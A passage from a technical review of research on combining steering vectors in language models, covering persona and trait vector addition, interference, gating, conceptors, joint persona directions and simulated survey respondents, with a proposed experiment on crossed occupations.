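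For the remaining sums, there is a predicted direction of change but no predicted size. The researchers turned a 44-item personality questionnaire into everyday scenarios and scored the steered model's responses. Adding the Outgoing and Compassionate vectors gave high extraversion and high agreeableness, while subtracting Compassionate from Outgoing kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

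### All pairs of 19 traits

For each of the 171 pairs of general traits, Zeng and colleagues added both vectors to Qwen3-8B at layer 20, each at strength 2.5. The table lists their three labels and how often each occurred. Falls in a trait's score are measured from the highest score it had reached under its own vector. Natural traits are those the model shows without steering, and steerable traits are those that need the vector.

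| Label | Definition | Two steerable traits | One natural, one steerable | Two natural traits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points | 35 | 26 | 3 | 64 |
| Dominant | one trait scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20 points | 45 | 22 | 0 | 67 |
| Destructive | both traits fall by more than 20 points | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
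| All pairs | | 120 | 48 | 3 | 171 |

All 40 destructive pairs combine two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a natural trait acts as an anchor, but this pattern may have little to do with adding vectors, because a natural trait's score can stay high even if the vector does nothing. The 120 pairs of two steerable traits are a better test of addition, and only 35 of them (29%) were constructive.

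Even those successes may have been modest. The two scores in a constructive pair must add up to at least 100, and their sum averaged 106. Without the three pairs of natural traits, whose sums averaged 172, the average is 103. So either nearly all the other constructive pairs only just reached 50 on both traits, or the researchers applied the label more loosely than they defined it. The definitions also overlap, since a pair whose traits each fall from 90 to 60 is both dominant and destructive.

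*PERSONA*'s sum of Inventive and Nervous would receive none of these labels. Its nervousness score of 44.8 is too low for a constructive pair, and neither trait fell by more than a point, which is too little for the other labels. *PERSONA* checks whether the sum has the effect expected from the two vectors, whereas Zeng and colleagues check whether both traits end up strong, so a sum of two weak vectors can pass *PERSONA*'s test and fail theirs.

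### Did the vectors push the model too far?

Adding two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c moves an activation √(2 + 2c) times as far as adding either one. For perpendicular vectors, this factor is about 1.41, so adding two at strength 2.5 each moves the activation as far as adding one at about 3.5, well beyond the range that Zeng and colleagues tested. Strong steering can lower a trait's score by making the text incoherent, so some pairs may have failed because of the distance alone.

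The average cosines fit this explanation only partly. They were 0.24 for destructive pairs, 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant pairs. If the vectors are equal in length, adding both moves the activations 1.57, 1.50 and 1.40 times as far as adding one. Destructive pairs therefore moved only slightly further than the others, and dominant pairs did worse than constructive ones despite moving least. Real trait vectors also differ in length, which could matter more than the angle between them. The cosines also fit poorly with Ma and colleagues' theorem, which predicts that positive overlap makes two traits easier to combine.

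The pairs that include a natural trait, one the model normally shows, are evidence that distance is not the whole explanation. Their vectors were added at the same strength, and none of these pairs was destructive. If the text had become incoherent, even the natural traits should have scored low. This evidence is weaker if natural traits have shorter vectors.

Conflicting meanings do not explain every failure either. Destructive pairs include evil with sarcastic, evil with angry and evil with sycophantic, yet a character can easily be both evil and angry. All three pairs involve the evil vector, so one especially disruptive vector may account for several failures.

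One control that could separate these explanations is to add the angry vector to a random vector as long as the evil one. If anger fell just as much, the cause would be distance, and if it stayed high, the evil vector would be interfering in some more specific way. Zeng and colleagues did not include random vectors of matched length. It would also be useful to shorten each sum to the length of a single vector, or to try lower strengths, since a pair that fails at 2.5 may work at 1.0.

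### Removing the overlap between vectors

If vectors interfere because they overlap, one possible remedy is to remove the overlap before adding them. Orthonormalisation does this by making the vectors perpendicular to one another, and it also rescales each to length 1.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tried to separate the Big Five personality traits by making their vectors exactly perpendicular. Steering one trait still changed others, and the procedure could also weaken the steering. They conclude that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", which limits how independently anyone can control them.

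The cosines in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) help explain the loss of strength. The agreeableness vector has a cosine of −0.55 with neuroticism and 0.37 with openness. If agreeableness is (1, 0), neuroticism can be written as about (−0.55, 0.83). Removing the overlap and rescaling turns neuroticism into (0, 1), which no longer pushes against agreeableness. But if the model expresses neuroticism partly through irritability, removing the overlap also removes part of what made the vector effective. The paper reports that strict orthogonality substantially reduced steering effectiveness, and suggests that removing the shared part takes the vectors outside the range of activations the model normally uses.

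Side effects can persist because perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, in a model that carries out tasks. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering with different vectors produced the same kind of behaviour. The paper interprets this as a shared behavioural axis of agency that does not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

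Some interference may also come from the examples used to build the vectors. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) makes vectors perpendicular and limits how strongly they steer, but reports that interference remains. In its experiments, the activations for coordination and power separated clearly, but those for warmth and sycophancy did not. The paper attributes this overlap to examples that were meant to show one trait but showed both. Flattering answers are often warm, and adjusting the vectors later cannot fully recover a distinction that the examples do not make.

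### Adding a language and a behaviour

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that adding vectors had worked poorly in earlier studies because those studies used unsuitable layers and strengths. They built vectors for answering in particular languages, for conciseness and for a refusal-related behaviour, and combined them in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

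Kang and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1, so that the chosen strength alone determined how far it moved the activation. Unscaled vectors can differ greatly in length, and the longest can dominate a sum. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the trait with the longest vector changes from layer to layer. Kang and colleagues then added each vector at a layer and strength that had worked well for that attribute alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

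They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its separate scores, one for each attribute and one for the relevance of the answers:

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

A single low score sharply reduces the harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. However, the researchers averaged each attribute over all answers before combining the scores, so a high combined score does not guarantee that the attributes appeared together in the same answers.

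Vectors scored higher than prompts when combining language with the refusal-related behaviour, and when combining all three attributes. However, the prompted models often refused, which lowered their scores. Combining language with conciseness is a fairer comparison, and there vectors generally scored lower than prompts.

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors are easier to combine when they are nearly orthogonal, but three kinds of attribute are too few to establish this. The cosines between their three kinds of vector were close to zero at most depths, though language and conciseness had a slight positive overlap in late layers. They offer this overlap as a reason for that pair's weaker results, which is doubtful because they added those vectors at early and middle layers.

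### Can both findings be right?

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) contrasts Kang and colleagues' success with the dependence that Bhandari and colleagues found among the Big Five traits. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams combined different things and asked different questions about them.

Changing the language of an answer leaves most of its other qualities intact, because a model can say almost anything in German or in English. Personality traits are much harder to separate. A judge will often see a more agreeable answer as less neurotic, whatever the angle between the two traits' vectors.

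Bhandari and colleagues also looked for changes in traits they were not trying to steer, while Kang and colleagues measured whether the intended attributes appeared and whether the answer was relevant. Side effects therefore count as interference in the first study but may go unnoticed in the second. Such side effects don't contradict *PERSONA*'s result, because the effects of vectors can add perfectly even when it is impossible to steer one trait at a time. In *PERSONA*, the Nervous vector also raised carelessness by 7.7 points, and the sum reproduced that increase as predicted.

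Strengths and layers differed as well.

| | *PERSONA* | Zeng and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Inventive and Nervous | every pair of 19 traits | a language and one or two behaviours |
| Layer | same for both | same for both | chosen for each kind of attribute |
| Strength | 1.0 each | 2.5 each, the highest tested | tuned for each attribute |
| Comparison | sum of the separate effects | each trait's best score alone | prompting |

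The studies that report success used moderate or tuned strengths, and the one with many failures used the maximum, which is the pattern overshoot would produce. But the studies also used different attributes, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A direct test would be to run Zeng and colleagues' 171 pairs with tuned strengths and separate layers.

### From two vectors to four

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did tune the strengths of their vectors, but combinations still became weaker as they added more. They built 36 vectors for writing preferences and used up to four at once in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The preferences came in compatible sets, such as those of an imaginary user who wants news summaries written like a children's book, in steps, with similes and ampersands.

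For each vector, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the most of the style while keeping coherence at 75 out of 100 or more. They then compared four ways of combining vectors:

- make them perpendicular, then add them at their individual strengths;
- add each one at a different layer;
- average them after applying their individual strengths;
- scale them to length 1, average them and apply one common strength.

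Every method involved a trade-off between style and coherence and lost much of the intended style as the number of vectors rose. Applying the vectors at separate layers, an approach Kang and colleagues also used, did not solve the problem.

Some simple geometry helps explain the trade-off. Suppose the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

| Number of vectors | Sum: movement along each trait | Sum: total distance | Average: movement along each trait | Average: total distance |
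|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Adding persona vectors together keeps each trait at full strength, but every vector moves the activation further from the original, which risks making the output incoherent. Averaging them keeps the activation close to the original, but with four vectors, each trait gets only a quarter of its strength. Scaling the average back up to full strength gives the sum again. If a trait needs most of its strength to appear, and the output stays coherent only within a certain distance of the original activation, then only a limited number of vectors can be combined, even if they are perpendicular.

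Combining the vectors may not explain every loss in this study. The researchers tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, but tested the combinations on summaries and emails. Many single vectors also worked less well on those tasks, especially summaries. A trait that disappears when four vectors are combined may already have been weak on that task, so the right comparison is with the trait's score when its vector is used alone on the same task.

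In both models, bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the most steerable styles, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works better for qualities that affect a whole text. If so, adding vectors together might preserve a profession's general manner better than a habit that matters only at certain points, such as asking about allergies before recommending a drug.

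### Sums that involve roles or jobs

*BILLY* (2025) comes closest to adding professions, because it merges vectors for whole, specialised personas. Some systems improve creative work by having several models with different roles discuss a task, which is expensive. *BILLY* aims to get a similar mixture of perspectives from one model in three steps:

1. For each persona, collect answers that express it and neutral answers, and take the difference in means.
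2. Merge the vectors into one before the model is used.
3. Add the merged vector while the model writes.

The neutral comparison suits addition because each vector measures a departure from roughly the same starting point. If the merged vector is a weighted sum, adding it has the same effect as adding its parts at that layer, so merging in advance saves effort but does not prevent interference. More creative output would also be weak evidence that the personas had combined, since one persona might produce the whole effect, or a general push away from the default style might make the text more original.

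*PERSONA* includes professions through the characters that the model plays in an 800-turn dialogue test, such as an empathetic family doctor or a food truck owner. Before each answer, the model reads the character's description and the situation and assigns each Big Five dimension a strength between −2 and 2. The system then adds up the vectors for the dimensions with a strength above 0.5 or below −0.5. In one scene, the food truck owner receives an invitation while his queue grows. The unsteered answer is composed and orderly, and the steered one begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you."

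Across six models, the judge preferred the steered answers overall in 73.2% to 90.8% of comparisons. It also usually preferred them for consistency with the role, so the trait vectors did not seem to displace the job. But the job came from a written description and only the traits came from vectors, much as when Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added a role vector to a prompted model. The baseline model had neither the vectors nor the extra step of choosing them. Prompting the model to be more nervous and less conscientious might have worked just as well.

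The choice of strengths mattered. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the preference rate fell from 83.4% to 75.2% when the system could choose only −1, 0 or 1 for each dimension.

### Letting the context set the strength

A fixed strength takes no account of how far the activation already lies along a trait's direction. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, replace it with a small formula, called a gate, that calculates a new strength from each activation:

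α = w · h + b

As in ordinary steering, the activation then moves by α times the attribute's direction d, which has length 1. Each attribute has its own gate at every layer. Training sets the weights w and the number b, while the language model and the directions stay fixed.

Suppose the second of two numbers in an activation measures warmth, and let d = (0, 1), w = (0, −1) and b = 3. For a cold answer at (4, 0), the gate gives a strength of 3 and moves the activation to (4, 3). For an answer already at (4, 2.5), it gives a strength of 0.5 and also moves the activation to (4, 3). A constant strength of 3 would have moved the second answer to (4, 5.5). Real gates need not behave this way, but the example shows how they could prevent overshoot. If another vector has already made the answer warmer at one layer, the warmth gate at the next layer can add less.

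The researchers trained the gates to make example answers more probable. In their main method, they trained all the gates for a combination together, on answers that showed all of its attributes. They tested nine models on 126 combinations, each pairing a language with one end of a behavioural scale, such as formal to informal or funny to serious. None of the combinations involved a profession. The scores are harmonic means, as in Kang and colleagues' study.

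| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first already active | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| *ORBIT*, which rotates activations instead of adding to them | 48.2 |

Gates trained together scored 32.9 points higher than constant steering strengths and 10.1 points higher than prompts. They also did less damage to general knowledge than constant strengths did. On four benchmarks, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with these gates and 41.6% with constant strengths.

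The low score for constant strengths does not refute Kang and colleagues' findings. They added each vector at one chosen layer, whereas the constant-strength method here added vectors at every layer with the same strength, giving it many more chances to push the activation too far.

This success also doesn't support the compositional claim, because the best gates were trained on examples of the combination. Gates trained on each attribute separately scored 17.7 points lower. The fixed directions are evidently enough to produce both attributes, but finding suitable strengths required examples in which the two occurred together. Under the additive model, those examples provide information about the interaction.

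*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) applies a similar idea to personality, learning each new trait vector from activations that earlier vectors have already shifted. Without this step, several traits appeared together significantly less often, which again suggests that vectors learned separately are not the best ones to combine.

### Combining filters instead of vectors

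A single direction may be too simple to represent a concept. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, represent each concept with a conceptor, a matrix that acts as a soft filter on activations. An ordinary projection keeps a direction entirely or deletes it, while a conceptor multiplies the activation's component along each direction by a number between 0 and 1. If a direction has strength σ in the concept's examples, that number is

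γ = σ / (σ + 1/α²)

The setting α, called the aperture, controls how much the filter lets through. With α = 1, a direction of strength 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one of strength 1 keeps 50%.

Conceptors combine by logical operations instead of addition. When two filters have the same main directions, with values a and b along one of them, the rules are

NOT: 1 − a

AND: 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1)

OR follows from the rules for NOT and AND, since "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)". The table shows the rules applied to invented filters for warmth and for a judge.

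| Direction | Warmth | Judge | Warmth AND judge | Warmth OR judge | Warmth AND NOT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing people | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Comfort | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Legal reasoning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

AND would be a poor way to make a warm judge, despite its name, because it keeps what the two filters share and loses most of the comfort and the legal reasoning. OR keeps all three directions and is closer to what a combined persona needs, but Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues concentrate on AND and AND NOT.

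Combining two concepts with AND requires them to overlap, but overlap tends to cause trouble for vector addition. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentiment and political leaning overlapped too little (about 0.19) for AND to be meaningful, while views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights overlapped enough (about 0.50). AND NOT worked in both cases, since removing one concept does little harm to another that hardly overlaps with it.

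The clearest measured gain from conceptors is in text quality. They produced degenerate output in 13% of cases, compared with 58% for additive methods, and steered at least as well at layers where a concept occupied several dimensions. These figures come from steering towards sentiment, political leaning and depression, so they do not show that conceptors combine personas better than vectors do.

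Personas would raise a further problem, because these filters preserve the difference between the two ends of a scale but do not select one of them. The researchers built each filter from examples of both ends together, such as positive and negative sentences. In the Gemma models, the ten main directions of the pooled sentiment examples contained at least 95% of the usual difference-in-means vector, compared with about 10% for either end alone. A filter built from warm and severe answers would therefore keep the whole scale from warmth to severity, and a prompt or a vector would still have to move the judge towards the warm end.

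## Combined personas measured directly

Experiments that combine separate persona directions, such as *PERSONA*'s sum of Inventive and Nervous, can only reach activations that those directions can produce. The reverse test is to extract a joint direction from answers that express the combined persona, then calculate how much of it the separate directions explain.

### Two thousand characters and eight functions

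*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, by Liu Zai and colleagues, applies this test to personality. The traits come from a typology based on Carl Jung's work, which distinguishes thinking (T), feeling (F), sensing (S) and intuition (N), each in an introverted (i) and an extraverted (e) form. A brainstorming assistant, for example, might need both Ti, which stands for checking the logic of an idea, and Ne, which stands for exploring possibilities.

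The directions come from a collection of fictional characters:

1. Llama 3.1 70B played more than 2,100 characters, such as King Claudius and Aladdin, and wrote a short self-description for each. Its prompts included ten tags per character, taken from human ratings (Jay Gatsby's include "lavish" and "driven").
2. The model under study then played each character from its self-description and rated its agreement with questionnaire statements from 1 to 5. These ratings gave the character a score from 0 to 100 on each of the eight functions.
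3. For a single function, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring characters. The model answered five open questions as each of them, such as how they make major life decisions. The difference in mean activations between the two groups is the function's direction.
4. For a joint target, the researchers ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and again compared the top ten with the bottom ten.

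Each of the twelve joint targets pairs an introverted function with the extraverted form of a different function, so Ti appears with Fe, Ne and Se but not with Te. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B.

Ranking characters by the sum of their two scores is an imperfect way to find combined personas. A character who scores 95 and 65 ties with one who scores 80 on both, so the top ten may include characters who are strong in only one function. The same characters can also appear in both the single-function group and the joint-target group, and that overlap alone would make the two directions similar.

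### How much do the parts explain?

Let u₁ and u₂ be the directions for two functions, and u₁₂ the joint direction, scaled to length 1. Zai and colleagues used least squares to find the weights w₁ and w₂ that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the joint direction:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The unexplained part r is perpendicular to the plane containing u₁ and u₂, so the squared lengths of the weighted sum and of r add up to 1. For Ti and Fe in Llama, r has a length of 0.38 and a squared length of 0.14, so about 86% of the joint direction's squared length lies in that plane.

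The table gives the length of the unexplained part. The first three rows are averages.

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint direction and its own two functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Joint direction and two unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Random vector and two functions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best-explained target (Ni and Te) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
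| Worst-explained target (Si and Ne) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The comparison with random vectors is easy to pass because a plane covers only 2 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The comparison with unrelated functions is more informative. There, an unexplained part of 0.77 leaves about 41% of the squared length in the plane, so directions for different functions must have something in common.

Part of this overlap may come from the questionnaire. Positively worded statements make up 70% of each score and negatively worded ones 30%, so a character who fully agrees with every statement scores 70 on all eight functions, and one who fully disagrees scores 30. Any two directions could therefore share a component that separates characters who tend to agree with statements from those who tend to disagree. The specific functions still matter, because using the right pair halves the unexplained length in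 every model.

#### Is the unexplained part an interaction?

The unexplained part may be noise. Each direction depends on only ten characters per side, so a different ten would give a somewhat different direction. If two extractions of the same joint direction had a cosine similarity of 0.92, fitting one to the other would leave an unexplained part of √(1 − 0.92²) = 0.39, even with no interaction. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeated their extractions of the same role in Qwen, the average cosines between them corresponded to unexplained parts of 0.21 to 0.40. Their method was different, but noise of this size could account for much of the result. Zai and colleagues do not report repeating their extraction with other characters.

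The fit also has an advantage that a real prediction would lack, because it chooses the weights after seeing the joint direction. The compositional claim requires a rule fixed in advance, such as adding the two directions at equal strength. The published figures make it possible to estimate how well that rule would do. If u₁ and u₂ also have length 1, their cosine c follows from

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂c = 1 − ‖r‖²

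and the cosine between the joint direction and the equal-strength sum is (w₁ + w₂)√((1 + c)/2). By this calculation, equal-strength sums in Llama would leave an average of about 0.44 unexplained, compared with 0.38 for the fitted sums. For most pairs, then, simple addition would do nearly as well.

Ti and Ne are an exception, with fitted weights of 0.93 and 0.25 in Llama. An equal-strength sum would leave about 0.63 unexplained instead of 0.37. The joint direction has a cosine of about 0.90 with Ti but only 0.12 with Ne. This matters because Ti and Ne are the only joint target the researchers tested by steering.

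#### Why Gemma's low figure is misleading

Gemma's average of 0.19 is weaker evidence for composition than it appears, because the unexplained part for unrelated functions is also smaller in Gemma than in other models, at 0.38. Zai and colleagues suggest that Gemma's function directions are simply more alike in general. Half of Gemma's targets also have one weight of at most 0.15. For Ti and Ne, for example, the weights are 1.09 and 0.11, so the joint direction is nearly the Ti direction alone. Five of the six targets with an unexplained part below 0.1 have one weight this small.

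The joint direction can lie close to the plane of the two single-function directions even when their sum approximates it poorly. For Ti and Fe in Gemma, the weights are 1.89 and 1.00, and the unexplained part is only 0.19. By the formula above, the two directions have a cosine of about −0.95, so they nearly cancel when added at equal strength, and their sum would leave about 0.90 unexplained. The joint direction also has a cosine of about −0.80 with Fe, one of the two functions it should increase.

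### Would the fitted sum steer the model?

The researchers steered each model with all eight single-function directions and gave it the questionnaire again, without asking it to play a character. Every score changed, mostly downwards. No score rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level, probably because most were already high. In Llama, subtracting a small amount of the Ni vector produced the highest Ni score. The paper does not compare these effects with those of random vectors of equal size.

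Steering Llama with the joint direction for Ti and Ne changed both scores together. Zai and colleagues did not steer with the fitted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, so their results don't show whether it would have the same effect. The geometry cannot settle this, because the 14% of the joint direction's squared length that lies outside the plane may affect the later layers strongly or not at all. A direct test would be to steer with the joint direction, the fitted sum, the part outside the plane and a random vector, all scaled to the same length.

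The scores are also hard to interpret. The eight-function typology is controversial in psychology and has much less empirical support than the Big Five. Zai and colleagues used it only as a set of labels and took their questionnaire from an open-source software project. All the scores are self-reports. The same model plays the characters, rates them, supplies the activations and reports the effect of steering. A higher Ti score therefore means the model agrees more with statements about logical thinking, but a reader would not necessarily find its answers more logical.

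The geometric comparison is still valid, since it would work with any two scores, but these issues limit what we can conclude about personas from the result. The characters were also not selected by profession.

### Two social cues in one conversation

A second test in activations uses social identities, which here belong to the user rather than to the character the model plays. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studies conversations that hint at the user's race, gender or age and end with the user asking for five film recommendations.

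For each conversation with two kinds of cue, such as race and gender, the researchers wrote two matching versions that each kept one kind and replaced the other with neutral remarks, plus a fully neutral version. They subtracted the neutral version's last-token activation from those of the other three versions to get a vector for each kind of cue and one for both together. They then fitted the combined vector with the two single ones, as in the Jungian study.

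Across five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a weighted sum of the two single-cue vectors left about 35% of the combined vector's length unexplained, compared with about 56% for one of them alone. In Llama 3 8B, the average weights were 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender, so both cues contributed slightly less than they would under exact addition, which has weights of 1.

This is clearer evidence of addition than the Jungian study provides, but it may reflect shared wording rather than combined identities, because the combined conversation contains the same cue phrases as the two single-cue versions. When the researchers fitted the combined conversation's vector with single-cue vectors from a different conversation in the same condition, about 90% of the vector's length remained unexplained. Most of what adds up is therefore specific to one conversation, and only a small part could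 be a general representation of, for example, a Black or female user.

The recommendations changed less than the activations might suggest. Yan and colleagues measured how far the plots of the recommended films differed from those in the neutral version. With both kinds of cue together, this difference was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the differences with each kind alone. The measure may account for some of this shortfall, because the list has only five films and two cues may replace the same ones. The researchers note that the shortfall could come from the unexplained part of the activations, from how later layers use the activations, or from both.

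They also tried to delete the direction for one kind of cue while keeping the other. They ran 18 tests on three models. The targeted stereotypes became significantly less common in seven tests, and in three of those seven, the other kind of content stayed unchanged. In one of the successes, deleting the gender direction from Mistral-7B lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 16.9 percentage points and hardly changed the share of race-stereotyped ones. So one identity can sometimes be removed without affecting the other, but additive activations do not guarantee it.

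### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use language models to imitate survey respondents from groups too small to survey easily, such as Black Republicans. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), Rennard and Xypolopoulos used survey answers, not activations, to test whether models combine the identities that define such a group.

The human data came from 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, conducted between 2017 and 2021. The study used age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education, but not occupation. Eight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, estimated how 1,000 people with one, two or three of these characteristics would answer each question. The full dataset contains about 21 million simulated answer distributions.

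#### One identity or the sum of two

The main analysis uses the models' errors to trace which identities they took into account. For each group and question, the error vector e is the simulated share for each answer minus the real share. If a model makes one characteristic error for women and another for Republicans, its error for Republican women should show which of the two identities influenced its answer. Two predictions compete:

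- The additive prediction is e_A + e_B, the sum of the errors for the two single identities.
- The single-feature prediction is either e_A or e_B, whichever is closer to the actual error.

The single-feature prediction had the higher cosine similarity to the actual error in 75% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the model.

These rates are less decisive than they look, because the single-feature prediction has the advantage of being the better of two candidates, chosen after the fact. Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran the same comparison on artificial data with realistic noise. The single-feature prediction won 40.3% of the time when the errors were additive and 84.3% when only one identity counted. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 78.4% is 87% of the way from the first figure to the second. The results were similar when models answered as one respondent at a time, and telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both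 identities made no difference.

#### Why the length ratio is weaker evidence

The researchers also report that the actual error for two identities had a median length 0.59 times that of the additive prediction. A ratio near 0.5 can arise even when identities add perfectly, so the shorter length may not mean that something is missing from the combination.

Suppose a model overestimates support for a policy by 10 points for everyone, plus 1 point for women and 2 points for Republicans. Its errors are then 11 points for women and 12 for Republicans. If the effects of the two identities add, the error for Republican women is 13 points. The additive prediction is 23 points because it sums the errors for women and Republicans, which counts the general error twice. The ratio of actual to predicted error is therefore 13/23, or 0.57.

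The models did have large general errors, between 0.8 and 1.0 times the size of their errors for pairs. Rennard and Xypolopoulos correct for the double counting by repeating the contest with the prediction e_A + e_B − e_pop, where e_pop is the model's error for the whole population. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini is 80% of the way to using a single identity. The correction therefore weakens the evidence from the length ratio much more than the evidence from the contest.

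A further test measures how each group's answers differ from the population's, separately for real and simulated people, instead of measuring errors. Real groups' opinions were nearly additive, but GPT-4o-mini's imitations of them were not. Among real people, the additive prediction won 44.4% of comparisons, close to the 49.3% expected from perfectly additive groups with the same sampling noise. For GPT-4o-mini, it won 9.3%, compared with the 29.7% expected at its own noise level.

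An identity might have no effect on a model's answers either because the model's activations do not contain it or because later layers do not use it. Survey answers cannot show which explanation is correct, and the researchers leave the question to future work on activations. Yan and colleagues' result makes the second explanation plausible, but their models were recommending films to a user rather than imitating a respondent.

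### Injecting thirteen attributes at once

If prompts lose some identities, vectors might preserve them. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors for 13 attributes from the World Values Survey, including sex, education, social class, religion and occupational group. It is one of the few studies to inject an occupation together with demographic attributes.

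For each attribute, GPT-4o wrote 40 relevant questions, and for each value of the attribute, five instructions to adopt that identity. The vector for a value is the model's average activation when answering with that value minus its average over all values of the same attribute:

d(manager) = mean(manager) − mean(all occupational groups)

This resembles an occupation's shift in the additive model, but it comes from separate experiments on each attribute rather than a crossed set, so the instructions may mix attributes. For example, the paper's example for low income describes a person working two minimum-wage jobs. A low-income vector built from such instructions could already carry information about occupation, and adding an occupation vector would count it twice.

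To simulate a respondent, the researchers describe the person in the prompt and add the matching vectors while the model reads and answers. They add each attribute's vector at its own layer rather than summing all the vectors at one layer. Living arrangements are in the lower layers, religion and immigration status are in the middle, and sex and occupation are among the attributes in the upper layers. The researchers also add a vector for one of five languages, and random noise so that respondents with the same attributes can differ.

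Wang and colleagues simulated 100 people from the survey and compared the distribution of their answers with the real one using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the divergence was 0.48 with the full method and 1.22 with only a description in the prompt. Removing the demographic vectors raised it to 0.97, and removing the noise raised it to 0.72. Assigning attributes to layers at random gave 1.05 and 1.41 in two trials, both worse than leaving out the demographic vectors. They had chosen the layers for their match with human answers, so part of the full method's advantage may come from that selection.

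#### Why a matching total is not enough

These scores pool all the simulated people, and the paper reports no comparison with human data for joint groups such as female managers. A method can match the total while getting every joint group wrong. Suppose each of four groups has 25 people, and the table shows how many in each group agree with a statement.

| Group | Real people | Simulated people |
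|---|---|---|
| Female managers | 20 | 5 |
| Male managers | 5 | 20 |
| Female clerks | 5 | 20 |
| Male clerks | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The totals match, and so do the figures for all women, all men, all managers and all clerks (25 each). The failure is visible only in the joint groups, and with 100 simulated people and 13 attributes, most of those groups would be too small to check reliably.

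The vectors may have helped just by making the simulated people more varied, as the noise did. The researchers could test this by giving each simulated person someone else's vectors. If the pooled answers matched the human data equally well, the improvement would have little to do with representing the right identities.

### An experiment on crossed occupations

An experiment combining these designs could test the compositional claim for professions by crossing several occupations with several traits, including a "no occupation" row and a "no trait" column. Six occupations and five traits would give 7 × 6 = 42 combinations. With the 90 shared questions that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used, one run would take 3,780 answers, far fewer than the 330,000 role-play answers per model used to map 275 roles.

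The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Prompt the model for every combination and record its activations on the same questions, using several wordings of each prompt.
2. Check that each answer expresses both the occupation and the trait. Report how many answers fail, because discarding many from one combination could distort its average.
3. Divide the questions into two halves. Extract the vectors for the parts from one half and the joint directions from the other, so that they do not share the same noise.
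4. Predict each joint direction by adding the occupation vector and the trait vector at full strength, with no fitted weights.
5. Compare the unexplained part with what remains when one extraction of the joint direction is used to predict another. Only an excess over this level is evidence of an interaction.
6. Steer the unprompted model with the joint direction, the predicted sum, the unexplained part and a random vector of equal length, and count the answers that express both qualities.

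Replacing the traits with demographic groups would test, for example, whether a model's representation of a female surgeon contains anything beyond its representations of a surgeon and a woman. The prompts should differ only in the stated group, since added details could introduce other attributes.

The analysis also needs a suitable baseline. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that many bias audits can mistake two effects that simply add for an interaction, because they report one when a combination lies further from the average than either of its parts. On artificial data without any interactions, the usual version of this test flagged an average of 66 out of 738 pairs.

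Their alternative method fits an additive model to all the attributes and measures how far each pair lies from the model's prediction. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, it randomly reverses the signs of the individual deviations from the model and repeats the analysis 2,000 times. Reversing the signs keeps the separate effects and cancels the interactions. On similar artificial data, the method flagged an average of 0.09 pairs.

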